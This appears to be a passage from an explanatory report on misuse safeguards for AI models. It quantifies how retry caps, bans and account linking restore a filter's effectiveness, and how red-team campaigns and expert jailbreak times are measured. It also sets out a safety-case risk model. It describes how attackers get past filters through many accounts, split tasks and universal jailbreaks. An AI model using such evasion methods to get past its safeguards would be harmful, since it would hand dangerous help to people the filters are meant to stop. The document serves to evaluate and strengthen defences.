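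Providers can help each other detect coordinated accounts by sharing technical indicators, without exchanging whole conversations. Anthropic says it shares such indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. An IP address or payment fingerprint from one company can help another find the relevant accounts and test far fewer of them. But a wrong indicator could get an honest customer blocked by several companies at once. Each company should treat a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, give it an expiry date, and pass on a correction if the customer wins an appeal.

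## Measuring how much of the filter's effectiveness is restored

Caps, escalation, bans and account linking all try to undo the advantage that a proposer gains by retrying. A designer who wants to compare them can measure how much of that advantage each one removes. Let q be the filter's miss rate on a single attempt, P₀ the cumulative pass rate when the proposer can retry without limit, and P₁ the cumulative pass rate with the limit in force. Then

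share restored = (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − q)

Effectiveness restored is the part of the retry-caused rise that the limit removes, divided by the whole rise. A result of 0% means the limit changes nothing, while 100% means a proposer who keeps trying does no better than one who tries once.

The table applies this to a filter with a 1% miss rate and a proposer who intends to make 500 attempts. A cap of five means the system locks an account after five rejections.

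| Arrangement | Attempts possible | Cumulative pass rate | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | 99.3% | 0% |
| Cap of five, one account | 5 | 4.9% | 96% |
| Cap of five, 20 accounts | 100 | 63.4% | 37% |
| Cap of five, 100 accounts | 500 | 99.3% | 0% |
| Better second reviewer from the sixth attempt, one account | 500 | 42.0% | 58% |
| Cap of five, one account, correlated misses | 5 | 4.1% | 66% |

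The first four rows assume that attempts are independent and that the provider has not linked the accounts. In the fifth row, the second reviewer has an independent miss rate of 0.1% and judges the last 495 attempts. The last row uses the earlier mixture, in which the filter has a 10% miss rate on one harmful goal in ten and always stops the rest, so unlimited retries raise the pass rate only to 10.0%.

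When a proposer intends many attempts, the share restored is roughly (1 − q)^(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts the limit allows across all accounts. Twenty accounts with five rejections each therefore weaken the filter as much as one account with a hundred. In this example, the share falls to half at about 70 attempts, or 14 accounts.

The second reviewer is ten times as accurate as the first on harmful proposals, but it restores less of the filter's effectiveness than a simple lockout does because the proposer can keep trying. If the system also locks the account after five rejections by the second reviewer, the pass rate is 5.4% and the share restored is again 96%. Honest people then get up to ten chances instead of five, with very little loss of security.

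When misses are correlated, the cap leaves a lower risk than when they are independent, but it restores a smaller share because retries had weakened the filter less. An evaluator should therefore publish the pass rates along with the share. The share also depends on how many attempts someone intends to make. The cap of five restores 54% against someone who intends only ten.

The same measure applies when only some failures lead to a ban. At the 5% ban rate used earlier, a proposer with one account succeeds 16.7% of the time, so the bans restore 84% of the filter's effectiveness. If the proposer has ten accounts, the bans restore 16%.

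The same cap would lock out 56% of harmless people who submit 500 proposals if the false block rate is 1%, but about 0.02% if the rate is 0.1%.

### Testing whole campaigns

In a real system, an evaluator has to measure all three pass rates. One group of testers gets a single attempt at each goal, a second can retry with the limits off, and a third can retry with the limits on. The evaluator assigns testers at random to keep the groups comparable. The groups must be separate because a tester who has found a way past the filter would use it again in the next condition.

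The flooding test by Kodathala and colleagues has most of these parts. If the baseline is their simulated approver's 20% miss rate for a changed name, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60% restored 50% to 69% of the lost effectiveness.

Each result should describe a whole campaign. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that the evaluator SecureBio had marked for refusal. That gives a miss rate per request, but it does not show whether a person who needed several of those answers and kept asking would get them. OpenAI comes closer with a test in which automated attackers adapt over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. But OpenAI runs that test without the safeguards around the model, so it measures the effect of retries on the model alone.

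The evaluator should record which accounts belong to which campaign and hide that record from the system under test, which has to link the accounts itself. Comparing the system's links with the record shows how often it missed a link and how often it joined honest accounts to a campaign.

A test also needs goals that depend on getting past the filter. For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and capable models without such strict training could answer. If a weak model can do the task, success shows little about the filter. If the guarded model never refuses, a cap on rejections never takes effect. Two older Claude models answered more than 99.9% of one widely used set of misuse questions without refusing. Of the 4,800 questions Brown and colleagues generated, only 50 on biology passed this selection, along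 with some on computer security.

For split tasks, the baseline q is the success rate when a tester asks for the whole task at once. On this benchmark, splitting the questions raised attackers' success rate against GPT-5 from 1.3% to as much as 50.6%, so a stateful monitor that lowered the rate to 25% would restore 52% of the effectiveness lost to splitting.

Testers also need a reason to try hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiring contractors for their skill at getting past safeguards and paying them a bonus for success. Members of the public would earn money only for requests they get answered. No tester should own shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a release. Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would, and be free to change their approach after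 each rejection.

The evaluator then fixes a budget of attempts, accounts, time and money. If a developer reports only that its testers failed, readers cannot tell whether they had one account or a hundred. In the example above, the filter regains 96% of its effectiveness against someone with one account and none against someone with a hundred. Repeating the test with one, five and twenty accounts would show how quickly the protection declines. Some methods, such as using stolen accounts, are illegal for testers but available to criminals, so Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust the results to allow for these methods.

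A test compresses months of activity into days, so its timing needs particular care. If reviewers take two days to close an account, a one-day test ends before any ban takes effect. Clymer and colleagues describe the same problem with safeguards that the developer retrains every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. A real attacker might need only three answers a day, whereas a tester with a working method could collect every answer on the list before the next update. Their hypothetical developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three successful requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

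Enforcement, including account closure, has to stay on for the group that tests the limits. Testers whose accounts can't be closed can keep retrying, just like testers with the limits off. Their results show how much damage retries do, but would be the same whether the real system banned people after five rejections or never.

Constant bans would leave testers little time to look for weaknesses, so Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers keep their accounts and telling them when they would have lost one. For each account they would have lost, the evaluator adds to their score the time needed to replace it. A separate team measures how long it takes to get another account past the identity checks. If a tester works for ten hours and would have lost eight accounts that each take three hours to replace, the score is 34 hours. This method assumes that a banned person can always get back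 in by spending more time. If most people can get only one account, a ban ends the campaign, and added hours do not represent that well.

Alongside the attack results, the evaluator should report how many honest users the same limits locked out, for how long, and how many regained access on appeal. Replaying a month of ordinary traffic through the limits would give a first estimate, although it would not show how people change their requests after a refusal. The sample should include security staff, biologists and others whose work often triggers the filter, with a separate figure for each group.

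Small tests give imprecise estimates. If none of 20 independent campaigns succeeds, the true pass rate could still be as high as 13.9% at the 95% confidence level. In the example with 500 intended attempts, the share restored could then be as low as 87%. Measuring a pass rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 campaigns, which is practical with automated attackers but rarely with human experts.

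### Effort in expert hours

Evaluators who cannot run hundreds of campaigns often report how much work it took to defeat the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, times its experts as they look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, the measure covers harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model, so it is closer to a campaign than to a single request.

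The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The other 2025 figures below come from Davies. For 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the institute's result for GPT-5.5, and the security vendor Penligent summarises the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's system card.

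| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological | over 7 hours |
| One model with uneven safeguards | Biological | about 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Computer security | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Computer security | some within hours |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is progress, but we can't assume it applies to other models or subjects. Developers have put much of their effort into biology, and Davies reports a range from about 30 minutes to five hours between recent models from different companies. By the end of 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It found more in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch.

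OpenAI changed its safeguards after both of the 2026 tests. The institute could not verify the final configuration for GPT-5.5, and it expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to uncover methods similar to those OpenAI had addressed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity, even though they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked their attempts. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed. One part of that work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the computation used to run the model under attack.

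Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve. A novice would probably need much longer than an expert to find a new method, but very little time to copy a published one. The ten-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. Automation also makes human hours harder to interpret, because an attacker may be able to replace some expert time with computing. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

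The published times do not show how many attempts or accounts an attacker would need. Suppose an expert submitted one attempt a minute for seven hours and the filter rejected all but the last. With a cap of five rejections per account, the expert would use up 83 accounts and succeed on the 84th. If replacing each account took an hour, the attack would take 90 hours instead of seven. Real testers spend much of their time thinking and preparing, so they would lose fewer accounts. Still, the effort needed to defeat the same filter could vary greatly with the limits around it.

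### From effort to an estimate of risk

A developer also needs to know whether seven hours, or 90, is enough to prevent harm. Clymer and colleagues answer this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a fixed threshold. The calculation has five steps:

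1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. Testers try to get answers, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained as time passes. An answer scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's.
3. The developer adds the time that bans would have cost and combines the records into E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.
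4. Experts estimate how the chance of causing harm grows with the time someone invests, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version. They also estimate how long people persist before giving up.
5. The developer shifts the curve for the unguarded assistant by the extra time and calculates the expected harm per year.

If a person makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with the unguarded assistant. The safeguards delay the same progress by E(r):

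p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success with the unguarded and guarded assistants. The annual risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who try each year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The result that matters is the uplift, which is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second of these contains p_pre, apparently a misprint for the curve without an assistant.)

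Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people try each year and persist for 100 days on average. Each day adds 0.01 percentage points to a person's chance of success if they work without the assistant, and 0.05 points if they use the unguarded assistant.

| Assistant | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | n/a |
| Unguarded | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One day of evasion per useful day | 0.25 | 0.15 |
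| Two days per useful day | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Four days per useful day | 0.10 | 0 |

If an attacker loses one day to the filter for each useful day, and another to bans, the bans cut the uplift from 0.15 to 0.07. The safety case would account for a limit on retries through this reduction in uplift.

Safeguards can weaken after release, so the developer also commits to releasing the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, testing throughout the release, and correcting any predicted breach within a month. Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because people still needed time to carry out their plans.

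The authors call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious values. Choosing cautious values is harder for some assumptions than for others. The model fixes the number of people who try each year, although an assistant that made success easier might attract more of them. It also treats their attempts as independent, although one shared jailbreak would help many people at once. The simulation includes a sudden collapse of the safeguards, but it still assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts.

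A third assumption, and the one that matters most for account limits, is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Bans also cost money, expose people to identification, and may end a campaign, so the model probably understates how well they work against a frightened novice. A delay measured on novices would overstate how well bans work against an organised group that buys accounts in bulk. The safety case does not cover such groups, because it defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

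The model also assumes that nobody can succeed in less than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that need only a few requests, where a correction that takes a month would come far too late.

### When one success is enough

A critic can argue that restoring even a large share of the filter's effectiveness is worth little when the harm is irreversible, or when an answer is as useful to the next person as to the first. If 100 unconnected people want the same answer, and each has one account with a cap of five attempts, each person has a 4.9% chance of success. Together they make 500 attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Perfect identity checks would not help, because nobody has a second account.

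The cap reduces the expected number of successes from about 99 to 4.9, which helps if each person has to succeed separately to do harm. It achieves almost nothing if the first person to succeed publishes the answer.

OpenAI's safeguards for biology rest partly on the expectation that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps. The company is therefore less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer. Published answers would not fully replace tailored help, since each person's problems differ. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and a shared universal jailbreak would undermine it by giving everyone access to tailored help until the company fixed the weakness.

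Delay and cost also make some people give up. If the time people are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 hours, about 700 out of 1,000 would persist through seven hours of work, but only 11 through 90. Those 11 would probably be the most determined. The drop would greatly reduce harm that depends on how many people succeed, but it may not be enough when everyone can use one person's success.

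The UK AI Security Institute argues that even when answers will eventually spread, strong safeguards can provide an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer lasts only until people can get the same capability elsewhere. In computer security, the institute reported in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models, and no provider can ban a person who runs one at home. Limits on a hosted model may therefore give defenders only a few months in this field, which could be enough to repair many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.
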